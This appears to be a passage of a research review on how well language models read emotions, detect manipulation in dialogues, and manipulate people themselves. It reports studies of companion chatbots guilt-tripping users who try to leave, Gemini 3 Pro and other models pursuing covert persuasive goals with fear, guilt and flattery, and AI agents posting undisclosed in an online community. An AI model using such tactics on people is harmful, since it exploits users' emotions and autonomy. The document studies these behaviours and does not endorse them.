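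Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, report even lower accuracy, between 12% and 18% for four models, on 300 personal accounts of emotional events. The format matters here too, because the models could answer with any word, while the survey that produced the accounts covered only seven emotions. A sensible answer such as "irritated" might well have counted as wrong where the label was "anger".

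More recent models have also scored low against people's own labels. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, a page of results from the AttuneBench project, reports how well 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, identified what participants were feeling at particular moments in their conversations with chatbots. Nine of the 11 had an F1 score between 0.133 and 0.141. In one conversation, a TikTok comment about couples who start dating young had scared a participant with diagnosed anxiety, who then began to doubt that they had known at 19 what kind of partner was right for them. The participant's feelings were mixed and changed from one message to the next, which may be why such moments are harder to judge than a finished post.

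The AttuneBench figure isn't directly comparable with Li's 0.40 because the labels and the material differ. The page gives no human score for the task. The researchers also asked the models whether a chatbot's reply had acknowledged the emotion in a message, sometimes as an observer and sometimes as its writer. Most models did worse when answering as the writer, which fits Tak and Gratch's result.

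So a model may read a stranger's words better than another stranger does and still miss much of what the writer felt. The evidence that models do better than strangers comes from models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may have a larger lead. It is harder to say how many of the errors could be eliminated, since some come from mislabelled posts and others from feelings that don't show in the text.

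### What a friend knows

Li and colleagues point out that "I got a cup of coffee" can express different emotions depending on who writes it and when. Suppose Maya texts it to a friend who knows she hasn't left her flat for three weeks. The friend will probably see it as a small victory. If the friend knows instead that Maya has been trying to give up caffeine, she is confessing to a lapse. A stranger couldn't tell from the text how she felt about the coffee.

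The friend also knows how Maya normally writes. If she puts exclamation marks after everything, a plain full stop may be a bad sign. The friend can also reply, "How was it?" Shu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their experiment. Outside a laboratory, people hardly ever have to guess someone's exact emotion from a written passage, since a friend or a therapist can ask questions.

Showing a model more of the same post doesn't seem to improve its guesses much. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy was 40.4% on 1,000 extracts averaging about 350 words, and 40.6% on the full posts, which averaged about 1,350. The extracts already contained the text around the missing word, which probably held the most useful clues. The full posts added more of what the writer had chosen to tell Reddit, which may not be what a friend would have known.

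Knowing a writer's demographics doesn't help much either. In Li's study, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did only slightly better than those who didn't. Giving models the same details produced a statistically detectable improvement, but their median F1 stayed at 0.40. Malik and colleagues found that invented details about the writer's age, gender and culture changed which emotions models inferred from the same account. The models tended to infer weaker emotions when the supposed writer came from what the researchers call a Confucian culture. A friend might know that Maya plays down her anger, but a model that assumes this because of where she comes from is relying on a stereotype and will sometimes be wrong.

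Research on autism gives another reason not to expect too much from similarity. In *Do you feel me?*, autistic and non-autistic people watched clips of narrators from both groups and judged what the narrators felt. Viewers were less accurate about autistic narrators overall, with clear differences for sadness and happiness. If similarity helped a lot, autistic viewers should have had an advantage with autistic narrators, but the study found no significant advantage, though it could have missed a small one. These results concern belonging to the same group as someone, which is very different from having known them for ten years.

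None of these experiments asked the writer's friends or partner to guess, but a study of personality comes closer. For *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), the psychologist Aidan Wright and colleagues collected short daily video diaries, or longer recordings of whatever was on the speaker's mind, from more than 160 people. Models including ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA read each person's words and answered personality questions as that person would. The models' answers closely resembled the people's own, and also predicted things such as the people's emotions and stress levels.

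The University of Michigan press release *Say what's on your mind* suggests that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends do, but it also says that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison seems to rest on how well friends and relatives matched people's self-ratings in other research, with different participants. Personality is also easier to judge than a passing emotion in one respect, because it is fairly stable. A model could work out that Maya is an anxious person without knowing that she felt proud of herself on Tuesday.

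Wright's results suggest that a model can pick up some of what a friend knows about a person from a fairly small amount of that person's own talk. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations could build up a similar history with a user. This history would be partial, because the chatbot knows only what the user has told it, while a friend was there for some of the events and has heard about others from someone else. Friends miss things too. They may assume that Maya still feels as she did last year, and a partner who has upset her has a motive for not noticing. The parent in the doorway has known the child for decades and could still mistake resentment for indifference.

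A better test would have Maya and other writers label their own messages with what they felt, then ask a close friend, a stranger and a model to guess the labels. In a second round, the model would also get several years of messages between the writer and the friend. If it then guessed as well as the friend, most of what the friend knew must have been information that someone could write down. If it still did worse, researchers could look at what the messages leave out, such as evenings the two spent together.

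## Recognising manipulation in other people's conversations

Recognising manipulation requires a model to work out what one person is trying to do to another, whereas guessing how Maya felt about her coffee only required it to consider one person. Manipulators often choose words because they sound innocent. Researchers usually test this ability by showing a model a short conversation between other people and asking whether it contains manipulation.

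### Film dialogue

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the first dataset for this task, contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, each between two characters renamed "Person1" and "Person2". The paper defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Three students read each dialogue and said whether it contained manipulation. If they thought it did, they could also pick from 11 techniques, such as intimidation or playing the victim, and five vulnerabilities that the manipulator might be exploiting, such as low self-esteem.

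The three students agreed moderately on the yes-or-no question, with a kappa of 0.596, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same answer on 2,915 dialogues, and the scores below come from these clearer cases.

GPT-4 Turbo classified 66% of the dialogues correctly without examples and 72% after seeing three. These scores are unimpressive because 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, so always answering "yes" would have scored 69%. Llama-2-13B nearly did that, wrongly flagging 879 of the 899 harmless dialogues as manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312.

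Wang and colleagues concluded that models tend to mistake rude language for manipulation. While using ChatGPT and GPT-4, they had noticed that swearing alone could cause a false alarm. The count of 312 fits this, but doesn't show how many of those dialogues were just rude. The way the researchers chose the dialogues may also have raised the count. GPT-4 Turbo had already flagged most of the candidates in a first search of the film scripts, so it was unusually likely to misclassify the harmless ones.

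Rudeness is a poor guide to manipulation. Someone who shouts "Move your bloody car!" is rude but open about what they want, whereas the parent who says "I'll be fine here alone, as always" is polite. GPT-4 Turbo did badly at identifying the parent's tactic, playing the victim. It flagged 88% of the dialogues that annotators had marked with this tactic, but the annotators had marked only about one in 18 of all the dialogues it flagged.

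### Later tests

One response, tested in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (Ma, Na and colleagues, 2024), was to have GPT-4 summarise what each speaker was trying to achieve before judging whether a dialogue was manipulative. On a sample of the film dialogues, its accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. It missed 130 manipulative dialogues instead of 187, but its false alarms rose from 96 to 110, so the prompt had also made it readier to label a dialogue manipulative. Ma and colleagues consider the extra false alarms acceptable because early detection matters so much for the victim.

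Reasoning in general was less useful. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024), GPT-4o scored 74% with a plain question and 72% when told to reason step by step. Its score rose to 76% with examples and 78% with both examples and reasoning. The examples may have helped by showing GPT-4o what the annotators counted as manipulation.

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) moved from films to reality television in *SELF-PERCEPT*. Their dataset, MultiManip, has 220 multi-person dialogues from the series *Survivor*. Half are manipulative, and the model has to name which of 11 techniques each contains. Their prompt has the model first list what people say and do, including mismatches between the two, such as agreeing with a sigh. The model then infers their attitudes and names any techniques. This prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from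 27% to 42%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 34%. These figures are far below the film scores because naming the techniques is much harder than answering yes or no.

The behaviour prompt had the opposite side effect to the intention prompt. It raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.20 to 0.31 but lowered its recall from 0.31 to 0.20, so the model named fewer wrong techniques but missed more of the right ones. *Survivor* is also an odd guide to ordinary life, because the contestants compete to eliminate one another, and a false promise that would be a betrayal at home may be a fair move in the game.

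In *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated voices to turn MentalManip dialogues into an audio dataset called SpeechMentalManip. They played the clips to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model that can process audio. It correctly identified 87 of 250 manipulative clips (35%) and 74 of 90 harmless ones (82%).

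This doesn't show that manipulation is harder for a model to detect in speech than in text. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen's results with text scores from other models, so the difference could come from the model. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro but rejected it because it flagged too many harmless clips, and a model chosen because it flags fewer clips will tend to miss more manipulation. The voices also came from software that reads one line at a time, which may not convey the reproach in "as always".

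### Models from 2025

More recent models catch nearly all the manipulative film dialogues, but they also flag most of the harmless ones. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 583 dialogues from MentalManip. The models classified 73%, 74% and 75% of the dialogues correctly, while always answering "yes" would again have earned 69%. GPT-5 Chat caught 96% of the manipulative dialogues, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 144 of the 180 harmless ones.

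Gao and colleagues also built ReaMent, a dataset of 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos. Its annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.52. On the dialogues where they were unanimous, GPT-5 Chat scored 71%, about the same as always answering "yes". The over-flagging therefore persisted with natural speech.

On courtroom dialogues, the same models flagged too little rather than too much. Of the dialogues GPT-5 Chat flagged, 94% were manipulative, but it found only 46% of the manipulative ones. A model that was simply too suspicious would have flagged too many of these dialogues as well. GPT-5 Chat may have missed manipulation because it treats hard questioning as normal in court.

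Much smaller models did better after training on labelled dialogues. MiniCPM3-4B reached 79% on the film dialogues, 80% on the videos and 91% on the court dialogues. The training probably taught it what these particular annotators counted as manipulation, since a model of this size is unlikely to understand people better than GPT-5 Chat does. These results don't cover the best models available in late 2026, which may use a different threshold for manipulation.

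### Why people disagree

Suppose Sam says to Priya, "Text me when you get home." If they are friends parting after a late dinner, this is kind. If Sam is a boyfriend who called her eleven times when she last forgot, the same words are a warning. If he is her manager, she may not feel free to ignore him. It also matters whether he wants to know she is safe or to check that she hasn't gone somewhere else.

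A short transcript may contain none of this. MentalManip dialogues average between six and seven utterances, and the video dialogues about 80 words. Coercive control, in which someone restricts a partner's freedom through surveillance, isolation and rules, develops over months or years. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to coercive control, opens with a woman who has stopped arguing with the partner who tracks her phone, so a transcript of their evening might look like a couple getting along.

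Definitions cause further disagreement. Wang and colleagues require the manipulator to benefit, which might exclude Janice's father, who made her feel guilty about New York because he feared for her safety. Yet their definition is broad enough to cover someone who apologises in the hope of being forgiven, since that person is using language to influence another person's state of mind for their own benefit. A model that applied the definition literally could flag many harmless conversations.

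A label of manipulation may be open to dispute even when all three annotators agree on it. All three called a dialogue from an X-Men film manipulative. In it, a mutant leader tells Logan that world leaders will soon return home as mutants and adds, "This is survival, I know you understand that, Logan". He presumes agreement and appeals to a shared identity, but one could also call this a recruiting speech by someone open about his aims.

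*IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) directly examines disagreement between annotators. The dataset contains 1,021 texts in Polish, mostly showing attempts to influence teenagers. The texts depict everyday situations, but DeepSeek-V3 wrote them, and people edited more than half to make them sound natural. Five people judged each text: a teenager aged 18 or 19, a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert. They looked for social influence of any kind, including humour and flattery, which is a wider category than manipulation.

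In one text, a mother criticises her son Kuba for wearing ripped jeans to school, compares him with a well-dressed classmate and warns that nobody will take him seriously. The teenage annotator thought she was belittling him and making him conform, and expected significant harm to his self-esteem. The communication expert thought she wanted him to take better care of his appearance, though partly by frightening him, and rated the likely consequences as moderate. The expert also noticed that Kuba used a technique of his own when he said everyone wears jeans like that.

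Annotators of these texts agreed far more on whether the target gave in (kappa = 0.91) than on how clearly influence was present (0.41) or how serious the consequences might be (0.14). The 0.91 figure excludes the many cases that annotators found too hard to assess.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the members of each group agreed on which techniques a text contained. On a measure similar to kappa, the psychologists and communication experts scored 0.38, and the teenagers, parents and teachers scored 0.29. Expertise may explain the difference, but so may the mix of roles in the second group. A parent and a teenager could both know a lot about quarrels over clothes and still see them differently.

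Annotators were also inconsistent with their own earlier labels. Each labelled 30 texts, went through about 174 others, then labelled the first 30 again. On average, they kept only 65% of their original technique labels. They kept 75% of the labels for showing disappointment, which is visible in what someone says, but 41% of those for "liking", a vaguer technique. The annotators became more confident, but their agreement with one another barely changed. Some of the changes may reflect learning, particularly among the experts, whose second descriptions were fuller. Either way, some of what looks like a difference in perspective between annotators comes from individuals who haven't settled on an answer.

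### Telling model errors from disputed labels

When a model's answer differs from the label, the label may be wrong. Chen and colleagues had eight new volunteers judge 100 of the film dialogues, half labelled manipulative and half harmless, all with unanimous labels from the original annotators. The new majority verdict matched the old label on 72 dialogues when the volunteers read the text, and on 56 when they heard the synthetic voices. Random guessing would match about 50. Human listeners would therefore probably have agreed with Qwen on some of the audio clips it appeared to get wrong.

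This doesn't explain most of the 2025 models' errors, which are in the opposite direction. The volunteers who read the text were less likely than the original annotators to call a dialogue manipulative, while GPT-5 Chat was much more likely to. The table separates the two kinds of dialogue because overall accuracy makes a detector that says "yes" too often look better than it is. Always answering "yes" would score 50% in the last column.

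| Who judged the film dialogues | Manipulative ones flagged | Harmless ones cleared | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, without examples | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 96% | 20% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 36% | 64% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, after training | 90% | 53% | 72% |
| New volunteers, reading the text | 62% | 82% | 72% |

The samples differ, so small gaps mean little. But GPT-5 Chat's 58% is well below the volunteers' 72%, which suggests that disputed labels explain only part of its low score. It is harder to tell how much of the rest is misunderstanding, because GPT-5 Chat may have detected the same pressure that the annotators did but applied a lower threshold for calling it manipulation.

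Another way to find errors is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) used 475 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum, each describing a partner's unhealthy or abusive behaviour. The researchers rewrote every post to cover all four combinations of male and female writer and partner, then asked four models whether each version described intimate partner violence, which includes psychological and economic harm. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

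| Model | Woman writing about a man | Woman about a woman | Man about a man | Man about a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 31.5% |
| OpenAI model | 16.2% | 14.8% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 30.6% |

When the writer was a man, all four models answered yes less often if his partner was a woman rather than a man. For the OpenAI model, labelled GPT-5o in some parts of the paper and GPT-4o in others, the difference was about 23 of the 475 posts. When the writer was a woman, there was no common pattern. Grok 3 and the OpenAI model answered yes less often if her partner was also a woman, while Llama 4 answered yes much more often. Gemini 3's figures need some caution because its results for the two same-sex versions are identical on all ten questions, which may be a mistake in the table.

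Differences in physical strength can't fully explain why the models' answers changed with gender. A threat from a stronger partner is more frightening, and a reader who knows nothing else about a couple might use gender as a rough guide to strength. But Llama 4 answered yes most often when both partners were women. Strength also has little to do with emotional abuse, which Llama 4 reported in 43% of posts by men about men and 32% of the same posts when the partner was a woman.

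The results varied even more by model than by gender. For posts by women about women, the OpenAI model answered yes for 15% and Llama 4 for 40%. Prama and colleagues had no expert labels to show which model was more accurate. The posts also give only one person's account of each relationship, and even an expert might want to hear the other person's before judging.

*Same violence, different answer* varied the language instead. It gave seven chatbots the same case of coercive control in nine languages and found that the protection they offered differed sharply between languages. The differences didn't follow how well resourced each language was, so a shortage of training text doesn't fully explain them. As with the gender swaps, the inconsistency is a problem however manipulation is defined, because the partner is tracking the woman's phone in every version.

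### False alarms

Most test sets contain far more manipulation than ordinary conversation does, which makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations (5%) are manipulative, and a detector flags 80% of the manipulative ones (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It would correctly flag 40 conversations and wrongly flag 95, so about 70% of the conversations it flagged would be harmless.

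- It finds 40 of the 50 manipulative conversations and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones.
- Of its 135 flags, 40 are right, or about 30%.

While building the MentalManip dataset, Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged in its first search of the film scripts, and judged only 464 of them (34%) to be manipulative. On the finished dataset, where manipulation was much more common, 79% of GPT-4 Turbo's flags were right.

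GPT-5 Chat would do much worse if it performed as it did on the film dialogues. It would find 48 of the 50 manipulative conversations but wrongly flag about 760 others, so only 6% of its flags would be right. That share would probably be higher in everyday conversation, because the harmless dialogues in MentalManip had looked suspicious to begin with. Raising the specificity of the detector in the example, so that it cleared 99% of harmless conversations, would cut its false alarms from 95 to about 10.

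The same arithmetic applies to Google DeepMind's automated judge, which checks a chatbot's messages for manipulative cues, and to a model checking whether its user is manipulating it.

Whether 95 false alarms are too many depends on how the flags are used. A counsellor who reads all 135 flagged conversations has much less work than one who reads 1,000. But an app that automatically warned people about their partners would do a lot of damage. Gao and colleagues recommend that people oversee such systems and treat them as an aid to making decisions.

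The detector's flags are more likely to be right when people choose which conversations to submit. Suppose 1,000 people each paste in an exchange that has been bothering them, and half of these are manipulative. The same detector would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 50, so 89% of its flags would be right. But it would miss 100 manipulative exchanges, and someone whose partner keeps telling them they are imagining things might take the all-clear as proof that the partner is right.

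## Chatbots that use emotional tactics on people

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. When a user says they have to go, the chatbot sometimes replies in a way that pressures them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) includes this example: "I exist solely for you, remember?" The companies that run these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer.

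We can't tell from the success of such a line alone whether the chatbot understands the person. We also need to know why the line worked.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user saying goodbye to six chatbot apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the chatbot, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the reply. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. The lead researcher said in the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) that manipulative replies were far more common than the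 team had expected.

The audit covered only the first few minutes with a new user. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters rather than a single standard companion. A chatbot playing a jealous boyfriend, for example, may cling because clinging fits the role.

In May 2025, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six fixed replies. Five used tactics from the apps, and the sixth was a friendly farewell. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

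| Tactic | Part of Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting at something they would miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint, in role-play | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressing for a response | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
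| Complaining that they are leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Another 3% ignored the goodbye, which the experiment didn't test.

Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, apparently measured in messages, but the most effective line added three or four messages and about 80 seconds. The comparison also somewhat overstates the tactics' effect, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while almost any question would have kept some people there long enough to answer it.

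Participants then rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing the conversation. Curiosity helped explain why "one more thing" worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, probably because they typed a quick protest and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. One participant answered a chatbot that pleaded neglect with "you're going to stop existing lol". That tactic seems to have made people less curious.

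Politeness also played a part in how people responded. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and replied politely in 43%. When Jessie told one participant that it feared being left alone again, the participant reassured it and added, "You take care of yourself too."

Guilt may have more effect on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" tactic worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, but neither is long enough to become attached to a companion. According to the Harvard Gazette, an earlier study found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

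The needy and coercive lines also put people off. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 70 out of 100 after the plea of neglect and 74 after the restraint, compared with 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after "one more thing". People rated the "one more thing" line as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it didn't make them more inclined to leave the app.

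Companions may also use tactics that are harder to notice than a plea. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, in conversations where the model had a hidden objective and GPT-4o played the user. When the user came for emotional support, the models' most common emotional tactics were flattery and encouraging dependence. They never flatly denied facts, and Yue and colleagues think this is because safety training penalises it heavily. Real users might well miss the flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people who saw manipulative and neutral chatbot replies side by side often overlooked flattery and politeness or accepted them as ordinary chatbot behaviour.

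### Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal

In the goodbye experiment, the researchers chose Jessie's crucial line. Akbulut and colleagues let a model choose its own words over a whole conversation. Their study, published in March 2026, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each person gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, then gave their opinion again. The subjects came from three domains:

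- public policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places
- finance, where people split an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one
- health, where they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the first, Gemini had a covert goal, such as turning the person against the policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative cues. In the second, it had the goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the third, people turned over cards that mostly argued for one side, with no AI involved. These cards offer a fairer comparison than balanced information would have, because the AI was also arguing for one side.

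The study looked for eight cues: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on sources such as the news media, casting doubt on the person's own perception or memory, making false promises, pressing the person to conform, and creating false urgency.

A language model acting as a judge searched Gemini's replies for these cues, but only in the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only in that domain. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal. So a model with something to argue for sometimes appeals to fear or guilt without being told to.

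The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched the labels of people working from written definitions only 57% of the time. Experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. They agreed only weakly with the judge (0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) and slightly less than chance with lay raters (−0.046).

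This makes both percentages uncertain, though the large gap between them is probably real. False alarms are also unlikely to account for the whole 8.8%, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model's sole task was to help someone reach a decision.

### Whether the manipulative cues worked

The next table gives the share of people in each condition who changed their views or backed them with money. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards. "Became firmer" covers those who began neutral or on the same side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The money was a bonus for taking part, which people could donate to a campaign, stake on their investment or exchange for a trial of the supplement.

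| Domain | Outcome | Gemini told to use cues | Gemini given only the goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy | Became firmer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Public policy | Committed money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Became firmer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Committed money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
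| Health | Switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Became firmer | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Committed money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy and finance, Gemini usually did better than the cards, but telling it to manipulate people added little. In these domains, the instruction made a significant difference only to how many people became firmer about their investment. On policy, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to, but persuaded about the same number of people.

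In the health conversations, by contrast, Gemini persuaded 55% of opponents to switch supplements when it was told to use the cues, and 41% when it was given only the goal. The cues may have helped, but nobody counted them in these conversations. The instructions may also have changed more than Gemini's tactics, since people rated it as more knowledgeable when it was told to use the cues (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about health made its conversations less engaging.

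These outcomes include anyone who moved towards Gemini's position, for whatever reason. Someone who changed funds because Gemini clearly explained the risks counts the same as someone who changed because it frightened them. The researchers therefore call the measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. They suggest that people did so much more in the finance task after talking to Gemini partly because a conversation, unlike the cards, let them explore technical details.

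Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to come round to Gemini's position when it had appealed to their guilt or fear, and more likely to when it had cast doubt on their sources or maligned a group.

These are correlations, so they don't show that guilt and fear backfired. Gemini may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. To find out whether guilt backfires, the researchers would have to randomly assign some conversations to include it. They tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

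Results also varied by country. People in India differed from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for example, they were more willing to act or commit money, but fewer of them became firmer in their views. The differences might reflect how they responded to the cues, to chatbots in general or to being asked for money. These results, like those for the Belgian and Chinese teenagers, make it risky to assume that a tactic affects people the same way everywhere.

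### Persuasion that relies on facts

Some of the strongest evidence of AI persuasion involves very little emotional pressure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 between October 2025 and May 2026. In text conversations about a policy, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a canvasser.

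The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

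Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots' most common approach was to be polite and give evidence, and those told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

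Hiding the persuasion doesn't seem to make it more powerful. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. However, the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and people may not often talk to a chatbot about economic policy.

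### Does successful manipulation require understanding?

A tactic can work even if the system using it doesn't understand why. Suppose an app tries a hundred goodbyes and keeps the ones that lengthen conversations. It would probably keep "One more thing", even if nothing in the app represented curiosity. Rewarding a language model during training can have a similar effect, because it makes rewarded replies more likely, regardless of why people liked them. Shi and colleagues note that chatbots can become manipulative this way without their developers intending it.

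A model can also pick up a tactic just because it is common in text. Many lovers in novels and online forums say "please don't leave", so a model playing a lover may say it too. The companion apps' replies to goodbyes fit this explanation better than careful tuning to keep users. The two most common tactics, complaining that the user was leaving too soon and pleading neglect, kept people for the shortest time in the experiment. An app tuned to keep its users would have more reason to make them curious, but only 16% of the manipulative replies did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because long-term users may respond differently to neediness.

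Neither way of learning requires the model to understand the harm. If training rewards replies that keep the user in the conversation, the model can learn that "I need you" works without learning that it leaves a lonely person feeling worse. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, also applies regardless of what the system understands. It depends on the technique and on whether it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

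The opposing view is that stock phrases are only the crudest kind of manipulation. A skilled manipulator suits the tactic to the person, such as guilt for a dutiful son or flattery for a vain one, and notices when it stops working. A system would need some model of each person to do this reliably with strangers, including what they care about and how they reacted to the last remark. Its success would show cognitive empathy, but not that it cared about the person or knew what guilt feels like.

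So far, experiments that tailor messages to individuals give this view only limited support. Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings as conflicting. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects in 2025. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring messages nor letting people discuss the issue with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

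Chatbots can try to tailor their arguments to the person they are addressing. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 AI agents posted more than 1,500 comments in an online community without revealing that they were AI. The agents adapted their replies to the age, gender, ethnicity and politics they inferred from people's earlier posts. The paper describes these tactics but doesn't test whether the tailored replies changed more minds than the same arguments would have without tailoring.

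The AI's persuasiveness is also weaker evidence that it understands people because making many claims is an important part of how it persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may help because it raises the chance that one of them will suit the listener. The AI made an average of 37 claims per conversation, and a persuader who can make that many has less need to know which one will work.

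Still, weak results for tailoring don't show that models lack any understanding of the person. Many attempts at tailoring use broad facts such as age or politics, and readers who shared an author's age group, gender and race were only slightly better than others at guessing what the author felt. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what someone tells it. Suppose a woman opposes facial recognition because the police once arrested her brother by mistake. A chatbot that addresses wrongful arrests instead of replying with crime statistics has understood part of her reasoning. Comparing chatbots with and without a profile wouldn't isolate this ability, because both could have it.

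Policy may also be a poor subject for testing whether a model can identify what would persuade a particular person. The same fact about taxes can persuade many people, but guilt depends on what each person thinks they owe and to whom.

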